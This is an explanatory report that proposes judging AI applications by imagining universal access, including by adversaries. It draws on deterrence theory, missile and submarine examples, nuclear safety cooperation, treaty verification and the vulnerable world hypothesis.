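# Stabilising and destabilising AI applications: asking what happens if everyone has access

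## What the test asks and the terms it needs

People who build, fund or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often have to decide whether a particular use of it will make the world safer or more dangerous. One way to decide is to imagine that everyone who wanted the application could use it, including adversaries, and ask whether security and institutions would become more or less stable. The test deliberately includes adversaries because a government judging its own project usually pictures only its own use of it, which makes almost any weapon seem protective.

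Formal verification is a technique for checking that software is correct. A programmer writes a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do and must never do, and a tool looks for a proof that the program obeys the statement on every possible input. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. If everyone had such a tool, banks and hospitals could prove that whole classes of flaw are absent from their code, and a thief could confirm the proof but could not use it to get in. The thief could also run the tool on somebody else's program, where a failed proof can point to a weakness, but the owner can run the same check first and repair the code. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, lists formal verification in *d/acc* (2025) among the techniques that make much better cybersecurity possible. Break-ins would probably become rarer but would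 not stop, because a proof covers only what the programmer's statement covers.

An AI application that made a mass-casualty weapon cheap to build would be destabilising. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, observes that nuclear weapons happen to need rare substances, which are expensive to refine and require plants with no other use. If household ingredients had been enough to set off a chain reaction, Sandberg thinks, wide knowledge of the method could very plausibly have ended civilisation. Owning such a weapon would not protect anyone from other people's, and a single user among millions would be enough to cause a disaster.

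### The terms

An application is a use of AI built for a particular purpose, such as finding software flaws or verifying a treaty. A capability is something an AI system can do, whatever the purpose. For example, reading computer code closely is a capability, while a product that scans a hospital's code for flaws is an application. The difference matters because much of today's AI comes as general-purpose models, whose capabilities serve many applications, including harmful ones. A good verdict on a code checker does not carry over to the model behind it, because everyone who gets the whole model also gets whatever it can do with viruses.

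A technology is dual-use if it can serve both protective and harmful ends. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, holds that most technologies are dual-use in some sense, which makes it surprisingly hard to sort them into offensive and defensive. Many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. A group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, though nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. The test removes part of this difficulty by supposing that everyone has access, since no group can do harm by withholding a vaccine that everyone already has. But nuclear weapons remain hard to classify even when both sides have them.

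Universal access is the assumption that anyone who wants the application, including adversaries, can use it. It is not a forecast, and it would not make everyone equal, because people with the same application would still differ in money, computing power and how much they have to lose. Access also has to mean that people can use the application in practice. Nielsen remarks that anyone can in principle modify an open-source web browser, because its code is public, but only a tiny fraction of the world's people could actually do so. The opposite assumption is exclusive access, where only one state, company or group has the application.

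The offence–defence balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. If a fraudster can run a scheme for £1,000 and a bank must spend £10,000 to block it, offence has a tenfold advantage. An application shifts the balance when it cuts one side's costs by a larger proportion than the other's. Halving both sides' costs leaves the ratio unchanged, but more people can afford a £500 fraud than a £1,000 one, so the number of attackers may still rise. Comparing one attacker with one defender is therefore too narrow for the test. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) usefully widens the comparison by treating society as a whole as the party that AI affects.

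An application is stabilising if it leaves people, states or institutions with less reason or less ability to attack, defraud or overwhelm one another, and destabilising if it does the reverse. "Overwhelm" includes cases without malice, such as an office that receives ten times as many submissions as its staff can read. The verdict applies to the end state, which is the situation after the application has spread and others have adapted to it. Conditions can be much worse during the transition, while the spreading and adapting are still under way.

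### The argument behind the test

The case for using the test has four premises, and the sections below examine each of them.

1. Useful capabilities spread, so an application that a few hold today will reach many others, adversaries included.
2. People can judge in advance, at least roughly, what universal access to an application would do.
3. Stability is worth having.
4. The answer should therefore guide what people build, fund and release.

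In *d/acc*, Buterin gives a rule of thumb for the spread of capabilities: if something is possible on a supercomputer now, it will probably be possible on a laptop in five years. A more general idea lies behind this, which Sandberg takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and calls the technology completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. The conjecture gives no dates, which limits its use, because an application that stays scarce for forty years poses a different problem for policymakers than one that leaks in six months. Whether people want a capability also matters. Sandberg judges that bans on human reproductive cloning seem to have held simply because very few people want it.

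People have a poor record of judging a technology's effects in advance. When Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether the gun would make war more terrible, Maxim replied, "No, it will make war impossible." Maxim was in effect answering the test, and he was wrong. Sandberg pairs this story with one in which officials failed to foresee how research would be used. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to prevent the work's publication, and American engineers translated Ufimtsev's book and drew on it for the stealth bomber.

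Sandberg still thinks foresight is possible under some conditions. It is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell long before anyone built a nuclear bomb that it would be far more powerful than conventional explosives, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Foresight is also easier when a technology improves gradually. Anyone who extrapolated from the abilities of earlier language software could foresee that large language models would enable new scams. Slow adoption helps too, because it gives people time to observe the effects. Foresight is hardest for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mix good with bad.

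That weakness is a reason to put the test to applications and not to whole models, but narrowing the question does not fully rescue the premise. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* contains a warning from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018)

 that bears on this: any equilibrium between rival states, or between criminals and security forces, will probably be short-lived as technology and policies change. If so, there may be no settled end state to judge, only a run of temporary ones.

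In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Buterin argues for stability on the grounds that where defence is easier than attack, fewer people die, conflict destroys less and wastes less time, and freer forms of government have a better chance. His example is Switzerland. But a stable order can be a bad one, since defences that protect a city's inhabitants can also protect a tyrant who rules them. Sandberg describes the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era who tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggression impractical. The peaceful order they wanted was also authoritarian. It is therefore more defensible to claim that stability counts for a good deal but other things can outweigh it.

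Acting on the test's verdict is harder when it calls for refusing an application than when it calls for supporting one. Suppose 20 laboratories could each release a destabilising application, and each independently has a 5% chance of misjudging it as harmless. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Sandberg calls this pattern the unilateralist's curse. When any one actor can impose the consequences on everyone, the probability that somebody acts by mistake approaches one as the number of actors grows, unless they coordinate or share information. For a stabilising application, having many independent actors helps. If 19 of 20 funders wrongly turn down a software checker, the twentieth can still pay for it.

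So the test is probably more useful to a funder choosing what to support than to one cautious laboratory choosing what to withhold. An application that fails the test badly calls for collective measures. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes one such measure, nonproliferation, which includes keeping the weights of potentially catastrophic dual-use models away from rogue actors. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model.

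### Differential technological development and d/acc

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002. The idea is that technologies with large commercial potential are hard to ban, and some developers will probably evade any ban, so governments and funders should influence the order in which technologies arrive, slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. In biotechnology, that would mean having vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before new biological weapons appear. Sandberg illustrates why order matters by imagining a history in which people invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, and so prevented the great epidemics in the Americas.

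Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, including Sandberg, turned the idea into a principle for research policy in the working paper *Differential technology development* (2022). They distinguished risk-increasing technologies from three kinds that reduce risk. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. Defensive technologies reduce the danger without changing that technology, as a vaccine does against a pathogen that might escape a laboratory. Substitutes deliver similar benefits with less risk, as clean energy does in place of fossil fuels.

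Sandberg's example of a safety technology is the permissive action link, a lock that the United States began putting on nuclear weapons in the 1960s to reduce the risk of misuse. The military resented the locks, was slow to install them, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. The order of development matters within a single project too, because safety features that engineers add late often achieve little.

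The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps the scheme under a new name. In both versions, the principle depends on being able to foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. The test also requires foresight, but a person can apply it without being able to influence timing.

Buterin's contribution is more political. His essay "My techno-optimism" appeared in November 2023 as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, as Fortune (2023) reported. It introduced "d/acc", in which "acc" is short for acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. In *d/acc*, Buterin restated in January 2025 the core idea that people should build technologies that shift the balance from attack towards defence, without handing more power to central authorities.

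Buterin thinks defence and decentralisation depend on each other. Where attack is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as a protector and keeping power permanently. A central authority that promises safety can itself be the source of danger. The podcast 80,000 Hours asked Buterin why both AI enthusiasts and people afraid of AI had welcomed the 2023 essay. Buterin replied that it took seriously both the fear that AI will kill everyone and the fear of a totalitarian world government that nobody can escape.

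### Where the test differs

Differential technological development and d/acc are advice about which technology to advance first. The test is about what the world is like once everyone has the application, and the two questions can have different answers. For example, fully developed quantum computers will be able to break nearly all current encryption, and Sandberg counts the race to deploy quantum-safe encryption beforehand as a clear case of differential development. The race is urgent because everyone's secrets are exposed if codebreaking arrives first. But once everyone can break the old codes and everyone has moved to new ones that resist quantum computers, new secrets are about as safe as before. The order of arrival can therefore matter even when the end state is good.

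The test also drops the assumption that responsible countries are in the lead. Bostrom treated developments that advance offence and defence equally as neutral for security, unless responsible countries made them. Those developments were an advantage to the extent that they widened the countries' lead over potential enemies. This exception disappears under universal access because potential enemies have the same application.

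Buterin comes closer to the test on this point because he wants technology that keeps people safe "without assuming" that good people or good AIs are in charge. But his d/acc programme is mainly about what to build, and it helps less with things that nobody should build. Nielsen raises this worry about "recipes for ruin", technologies that would be trivial to make and would threaten civilisation, if any exist. If everyone had access to one, it would be the clearest failure of the test.

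The test is a heuristic with no settled author. The most similar published work may be *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, which also considers society as a whole and takes the view that releasing an advanced AI system has global effects. That paper applies offence–defence theory to AI in general, whereas the test involves taking one application at a time and supposing that everyone has it.

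## When rival states hold the same technology

Cold War strategists in the United States had to think about universal access because the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and nobody could take them away. They began to ask which weapons made war less likely when both sides had them, and some of their answers were counterintuitive.

The economist Thomas Schelling, one of the most influential of these strategists, wrote *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) with the political scientist Morton Halperin. The book gives arms control three aims: making war less likely, limiting the damage if it comes, and reducing the cost of preparing for it. Having fewer weapons is not itself an aim, though it may help achieve these three. Schelling's *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960) had already described arms control that keeps each side's retaliatory forces but makes them less prone to accidents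 and less in need of striking quickly to avoid destruction. A country would then have reason to want its enemy's forces to be safer too.

Stability in this sense means that neither side expects a large advantage from attacking first (a strong first-strike incentive) or feels much pressure to buy weapons because the other side has bought some (pressure to race).

A low limit on missile numbers can slow an arms race but make a first strike more tempting. In *The strategy of conflict* (1980), first published in 1960, Schelling argues that when the worry is surprise attack, higher limits can be safer than lower ones. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate effectively, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target. If both sides have 200, an attacker can fire one at each target and expect to leave only 100. If both have 800, the attacker has to destroy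 seven-eighths of them to leave only 100, which takes three shots per target, or 2,400 missiles. Larger forces discourage a first strike in this way only while each missile carries one warhead. If each carries ten that can hit separate targets, 800 missiles can deliver 8,000 shots, and the attacker has the advantage again.

### How fear can cause an attack

Schelling's best-known illustration is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Perhaps neither wants to shoot, but each fears the other is about to and knows the other has the same fear. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two perfectly rational players could fall victim to this logic.

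The pressure to strike first depends on what a first strike would achieve. Suppose a government rates its losses at 0 if there is peace and 100 if the enemy strikes it. If the government strikes first, its losses are 20 if it can destroy the enemy's forces, because it suffers little retaliation, and 90 if those forces survive and hit back. Let *p* be the chance, in the government's eyes, that the enemy will attack. Waiting then leads to an average loss of 100*p*, so striking first looks better once *p* passes 20% if the enemy's forces are vulnerable, or 90% if they can survive. A government that believes there is a 30% chance of attack would therefore strike in the first case and wait in the second.

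Each government's fear of attack can also increase the other's. Suppose that each initially sees a 12% chance that the other will attack, through malice or by mistake, and that each percentage point of fear on one side adds half a point on the other. Each side's fear then rises to 12 + 6 + 3 + ... = 24%. That is enough to start a war if the two countries' forces are vulnerable, but far too little if their forces can survive an attack.

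The calculation is crude. Besides attacking or waiting, governments in a crisis can disperse their bombers, call the other side or back down. Few leaders would start a nuclear war because one average was a few points lower than another. But the large gap between 20% and 90% doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and it comes entirely from whether the victim can still retaliate.

### The security dilemma and Jervis's four worlds

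The political scientist Robert Jervis applied similar reasoning to states in general in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. People can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars. But before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, and a navy strong enough for that could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies.

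In a 1903 British army memorandum quoted by Jervis, W. G. Nicholson came close to applying the test. Britain and Russia were each considering a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson reasoned that if both countries built one, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. He still favoured building, because Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

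Two things decide how bad the dilemma is. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which Jervis divides into two questions. One is the offence–defence balance in spending, meaning how much a state must spend on defence to offset a dollar of offence. This mainly affects arms races. If it takes 50 cents, a build-up of $100 million leads to a reply of $50 million, then one of $25 million, and total spending levels off at $200 million. If it takes two dollars, the replies are $200 million, $400 million and $800 million, and they continue until one side gives up. The other question is whether it is better to attack or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. This mainly affects how dangerous a crisis is.

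The second variable is whether other states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can arm itself without frightening its neighbours, and an aggressor's purchases reveal its intentions. Jervis combines the two variables to describe four possible worlds, each with a nuclear version.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
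| **Forces for attack and defence look alike** | World 1, doubly dangerous. Both sides rely on vulnerable missiles that can destroy each other. | World 2, where both sides may be able to feel secure. They rely on land missiles that are hard to destroy. |
| **Forces for attack and defence look different** | World 3, where aggression is possible but gives warning. Both sides rely on missile submarines, and submarine hunting works well. | World 4, doubly stable. Both sides rely on missile submarines, and submarine hunting does not work well enough. |

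Jervis argues that defence has the advantage in a nuclear world, even though no country can reliably protect its cities, because deterrence has the same effect as defence. Attacking makes no sense if the victim can destroy the attacker in return, and a state can protect its retaliatory forces for much less than an enemy must spend to threaten them.

Leaders' beliefs about weapons matter as much as the weapons themselves. In 1914 trenches and machine guns strongly favoured the defender, so Europe could have been in World 4. But its leaders thought that whoever moved first would win quickly, and they behaved as if they were in World 1. Jervis thinks the opposite happened in the 1950s, when the superpowers' bombers and missiles were so vulnerable that the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood this. The test therefore has to consider what users will believe about an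 application as well as what it can do, because a submarine tracker that doesn't work could still help start a war if an admiral trusts it.

### Finding submarines and hiding them

Missile submarines are stabilising because they are hard to find. One side's submarine missiles are therefore of little use against the other side's submarines, so each side can build as many as it wants without forcing the other to respond.

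Suppose AI could combine sonar, satellite images and other sensor data well enough to follow every missile submarine at sea, and both sides had it. In the example above, the cost of striking first would fall from 90 to 20, and each government would be tempted to attack once its fear passed 20%. Equal access would not cancel the effect, because finding the enemy's submarines does nothing to protect one's own. Both sides would be less safe than if neither had the tracker, so this application fails the test. (A tracker that only one state has is a different problem.)

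An imperfect tracker would be less dangerous. If a country has ten missile submarines at sea and the tracker has a 90% chance of finding each one, it has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of finding all ten. If one surviving submarine is enough to retaliate, the average loss from striking first is about 66, so the government would wait unless it thought an enemy attack was more than about 66% likely. A 99% success rate lowers that threshold to about 27%. Most of the danger comes from the last few percentage points of accuracy. These figures assume that finding one submarine doesn't make it easier to find the rest, which is doubtful for AI. Submarines of the same class make similar sounds, so a system that learned to recognise one might soon recognise all of them.

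Jervis considered this world unlikely but explained how states could drift into it. A state that knows it would never start a war tends to assume that its rivals know this too, so it doesn't see why its submarine hunting should worry them. It could reassure them by giving up the hunt, but a navy has to study how to find submarines to learn whether its own are safe. It may also need to hunt the enemy's attack submarines, which sink ships and don't carry nuclear missiles meant for cities. Jervis thought a navy could probably protect shipping without threatening missile submarines, because the two missions are somewhat different. AI may make them harder to separate, since a navy might only have to retrain the same software on different recordings to switch from one to the other.

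Suppose instead that both sides had AI for hiding submarines. It might pick out the noises that give a boat away, plan routes around enemy sensors and control decoys. The cost of striking first would stay at 90 for both sides, so the application would be stabilising. The underlying capability is much the same as the tracker's, because a navy tests its hiding by trying to find its own boats. This shows why the test deals with applications rather than capabilities.

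A well-hidden submarine close to an enemy's coast is an exception, because it can strike with very little warning, and Jervis regards weapons that depend on surprise as almost always offensive. In 1978 he could reply that submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, but they have become much more accurate since then. Technology for hiding submarines is safest when the submarines stay far from the enemy and carry weapons suited to retaliation.

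### Missile defence

When states rely on nuclear deterrence, a missile shield can make a first strike more attractive, even though the shield itself can't kill anyone. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles and a shield that can stop 100. If one side fires everything, 900 get through. Say they destroy all but 80 of the victim's missiles. The victim fires those 80, and the attacker's shield stops them all. Shields like these protect much better against a weakened retaliation than against a full first strike, so when both sides have them, both have more reason to strike first.

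Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a weapon that can devastate cities but can't reach the enemy's missiles may be stabilising, because it deters an attack without tempting its owner to launch one. He compares two such retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. Jervis adds that a state able to protect its own population from retaliation could overturn the existing order, whether with a shield or by destroying the other side's missiles on the ground.

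Whether missile defence is stabilising depends on what it protects. Some of the arms controllers Jervis describes opposed missile defences around cities but favoured them around missile fields. Interceptors at a missile field help a country's weapons survive a surprise attack, which makes retaliation more certain and a first strike less attractive. Missile defence would pass the test if everyone could use it only in this way.

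In 1983 President Ronald Reagan, who wanted to protect people, announced a missile defence research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986 he offered to share the results with the Soviet Union, which was close to offering universal access. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not take the offer seriously and remarked that the United States would not even share dairy equipment.

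Gorbachev had good reason to doubt the offer. Jervis observes that leaders in general can't commit their successors, so a later president could have withdrawn it. Sharing would have removed the Soviet fear that only the Americans would have a shield, but with two leaky shields, each side would still have been better protected after striking first than after being struck.

Reagan's idea makes more sense if the shields are nearly perfect. If each shield could stop all 1,000 missiles, neither side could gain anything by firing first, and missiles would matter much less. The end state could therefore be good, but the transition could be very dangerous, because for years the shields would stop some missiles but not all. The effect of both sides having missile defence therefore depends on how good the defence is.

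Governments don't always want stability in Schelling's sense. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, accepts that the idea was enormously consequential and arguably laid the intellectual foundations for the 1972 arms treaties, which included limits on missile defence. But it points out that the United States pursued nuclear coercion alongside stability, although the two aims often conflict. A state that hopes to frighten others into concessions may want the same advantages that count against an application under the test.

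### Telling offence from defence

Critics have long objected that offence and defence are impossible to tell apart. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. France's foreign minister concluded that the only way to tell was to look into the intentions of the country that owned it.

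Jervis gives the critics plenty of evidence. German tanks broke through the French lines in 1940, but a well-placed French tank reserve could have stopped them. Even a bulletproof vest is useful to a bank robber, and Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look defensive because they have to wait for enemy planes to arrive. Nazi Germany's foreign minister expected border forts to change the politics of Central Europe, because they would keep France out while Germany dealt with its eastern neighbours.

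The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that even without a precise line between offensive and defensive weapons, practical people could see what lay well to either side. Jervis agrees and suggests some ways to tell them apart. A weapon that can't move, such as a fort or a fixed gun, can keep an enemy out but can't be used to invade. Russia used a wider railway gauge than its neighbours, which made it harder for any army, including Russia's own, to supply an attack across the border. Most countries at the disarmament talks agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker.

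Jervis also asks whether each side would want a weapon if the other had none. France would not have needed heavy tanks if Germany had not acquired them, but Germany would have needed them even if France had none, because nothing else could break through the French lines. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, the political scientist Charles Glaser (1997) generalises this comparison. He argues for classifying a weapon by comparing the offence–defence balance when both sides use it with the balance when neither does. This is very close to this report's universal-access test, and it avoids having to decide what a weapon is "really" for. For example, anti-aircraft missiles can help an invader and still make invasion harder overall when both armies have them.

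This reply only partly succeeds, because much of the benefit that Jervis expects comes from being able to see what a rival is buying. An aggressor has to build offensive weapons before it can attack, which almost always takes time and is hard to disguise, so peaceful states get a warning. They may get no such warning about software. A navy could turn a system for protecting merchant ships into one for tracking missile submarines without building anything that a satellite could photograph. If so, AI may push rivals from World 3 towards World 1 even when the difference between attack and defence is clear in principle.

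### Sharing nuclear safety technology

Some technologies pass the test so easily that a state may want to give them to its enemy. One is the permissive action link, the lock on nuclear weapons. If every nuclear power has such locks, a rogue officer or a thief is less likely to set off a weapon. Suppose the locks reduce each side's starting fear in the earlier example from 12% to 8%. Once each side's fear has raised the other's, the total is 16% instead of 24%, which is below the level at which even vulnerable countries would attack. But if only one leader has the code, an enemy could hope to prevent retaliation by killing that leader.

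The United States did pass on the idea to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. According to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, this was possible because both governments saw the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details about weapons. They write that the Americans shared basic designs, but Jeffrey Ding, whose study they draw on, writes that the Americans shared general concepts, which would have left the engineering to the Soviets.

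*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines American decisions about helping other countries, including the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan, with nuclear safety and security. Hostility alone doesn't explain these decisions. The Soviet Union learned about the locks on nuclear weapons during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, but the United States did not share its later locks with China in the 1990s, when relations were much less hostile.

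Ding's explanation is that the technology had become more complex. One official can describe a simple lock to another in a conversation. Later locks were closely tied to the design of the warhead, so explaining them properly risked revealing how the warhead worked. Complex technology also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people find hard to write down and usually pass on by working together. That takes long and close contact, which gives each side more chances to learn things it shouldn't. Scientists who already know each other can manage this risk better. American and Russian weapons laboratories built such relationships after the Cold War, and the two countries cooperated much more extensively than America and China did.

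The explanation is plausible, but it is based on only a few cases, all involving the same supplier. The simple locks were also the early ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of complexity from everything else that changed between the 1960s and the 1990s.

Later work with China suggests that experts can cooperate on less sensitive subjects. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that ran from 2014 to 2020, in which American and Chinese specialists worked on reducing the dangers of nuclear and radiological technology, including the danger from terrorists. Neither side had to explain its warheads to help the other guard against theft. Strategic competition has since derailed the two governments' engagement on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear threats.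 Their experts still meet unofficially, most recently in July 2026 at a centre near Beijing that the two countries opened together ten years earlier.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons for AI from the locks. The first is that experts who have already worked together make later cooperation easier, so it is worth starting early. The second is that the United States has to avoid making Chinese AI more capable while trying to make it safer, so RAND suggests that it may be safer to discuss how to manage risks and report incidents than to discuss technical subjects.

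### Which AI safety research rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues take a more detailed view of what is safe to share. They consider four ways in which joint research on AI safety could go wrong:

- It could advance the most capable AI systems in general, including dangerous ones.
- It could help a rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could reveal sensitive information about something else, such as the weak points of a country's power grid.
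- It could give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these to four areas of research in which people have proposed or begun cooperation.

| Area | What rivals might work on | A danger of working together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's security |
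| Protocols | Agreed procedures, such as what to report after an accident | States could shape the rules to favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and software for safety research | A partner could use them to build harmful AI |
| Evaluations | Tests of what AI systems can do and how safe they are | Methods that bring out a system's best performance can also improve it |

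Verification did well because checking a claim doesn't usually require anyone to learn how to build better AI. If a developer says it used a certain amount of computing power, a rival can confirm the figure without learning what made the system good. Bucknall and colleagues compare such checks to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory using only agreed sensors with a fixed resolution. The main worry is that a partner could build a secret flaw into the checking tool and later use it to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

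Protocols did well because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Two governments can agree on what counts as an AI incident without showing each other any code. The danger is mainly political, because states and companies have a history of using international standards to their own advantage.

The other two areas came out worse because it is harder to limit what a partner gets from them. A computing cluster that can run safety experiments can also train a harmful system. Evaluations sometimes include techniques for getting the most out of a model, such as telling it to "think step by step", which improves performance on many tasks. A good test for a dangerous ability also helps anyone trying to develop that ability measure their progress. Bucknall and colleagues still see safer projects in both areas, such as shared software for running tests, or tests of whether a model produces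 false or biased content.

The ranking reflects reasoned judgements about risk and leaves out how much good each kind of cooperation would do. An agreement on how to report incidents may be easy to reach but achieve very little. Verification could do more good because some treaties can't work without it. Bucknall and colleagues are also bolder here than RAND, which prefers protocols to technical work of any kind.

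Only part of the list bears on the test of what happens if everyone has access. Helping a rival catch up is a serious worry for a government deciding whether to share an application, but in this test the rival already has it. An application can benefit both sides in the end and still be unwise to share now, because of what else the rival would learn in the process.

### Checking whether rivals keep their promises

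Treaty verification is one of the more promising uses of AI if every state has the technology. If each state could check that the others were keeping an agreement, none would have to assume the others were cheating, and a state that did cheat would be less likely to gain a lead in secret. The United States and the Soviet Union did some of this without AI when they worked together on methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests.

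Both sides have to trust the tool. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a proposed device that would sit alongside an AI chip and provide reliable evidence of what the chip had done. If an American company designed the device, China might suspect a backdoor, and the United States might suspect one in a Chinese design. The rivals could design it together and make each other justify every choice. If they trusted each other too little for that, each could supply its own security processor, and the device would shut down whenever the two processors disagreed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless without a matching one in the other.

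Manufacturing needs checking as well. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised devices into the supply, the chance that inspectors would pick at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Someone who needed to compromise only one or two devices would probably get past this check, so it works best against large-scale cheating. Aarne and Petrie would add other safeguards, including guarded factories and a register of chips.

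AI could also help to verify older kinds of treaty, for example by counting missile launchers in satellite images. The same application can be stabilising or destabilising depending on what it reports. An inspector needs to know how many launchers a country has, while an attacker needs their current locations. A system that gave both sides live positions would create the same problem on land as the submarine tracker does at sea. Rivals could avoid this by agreeing to share only totals, or to use images several weeks old, which would be good enough for counting mobile launchers but of little use for hitting them. Such a limit is easier to enforce on a shared system than on one each state runs on its own.

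## When millions hold it: the most dangerous user

Deterrence between two nuclear powers works because each government knows whom to retaliate against and has a country to lose. If millions of people could build a weapon of similar power, victims could not identify some attackers, and other attackers would not care about retaliation. Someone who started an epidemic on purpose might be dead before doctors realised it was an attack.

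Deterrence would still have some effect. An extortionist who wants to spend the ransom has to stay out of prison, and an army can strike a group that holds territory. But threats can only reduce the number of attackers, and if the weapon is destructive enough, even a few are too many. When two governments face each other, it makes sense to ask what an ordinary government would do if it were frightened. With millions of users, nearly everyone would leave the weapon alone, so the danger comes from the worst few rather than the ordinary user.

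Defenders therefore need different methods for different attackers. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that makes this argument. Governments may be able to stop a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but they mostly can't stop a state's weapons programme this way, so they have to deter it.

### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world hypothesis

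In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers this and wants to keep it secret. But he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the US government believed him and banned nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, the students and lecturers it threw out would wonder what the secret was, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would find it independently.

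The government could then try to confiscate glass, batteries and magnets, though people would hide some and overlook many scraps. Bostrom expects extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what would happen to destroy many cities. In the optimistic version, a harsh police state with informers, constant raids and executions on the spot eventually brings the bombings under control. In the pessimistic version, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb.

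Bostrom argues that we were only lucky that real nuclear weapons turned out to need scarce materials, since nobody knew this before doing the physics. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

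- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody opposes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate on global problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation means an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

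The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a disease that would kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

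Bostrom also considers black balls that can cause disaster without a madman because, like the submarine tracker, they give ordinary governments a strong reason to attack first. Easy nukes are different because they can lead to disaster even if nearly everyone behaves well.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving towards easy nukes and warns against relying too heavily on governance. His warning matters because the protection Bostrom describes, worldwide surveillance in real time, would be very dangerous in the wrong hands. Even if the hypothesis is true, such surveillance could be worse than some of the dangers it prevents.

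History offers some reassurance. Maxwell Tabarrok, whose argument appears in *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?*, observes that attack and defence have both improved enormously in computing and biology over the past century, without the balance shifting much. He expects AI may turn out the same way. Part of the evidence in this debate is a graph of deaths in conflict, which shows no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that such deaths don't measure the balance, because they also depend on how often people want to fight and what they are fighting about.

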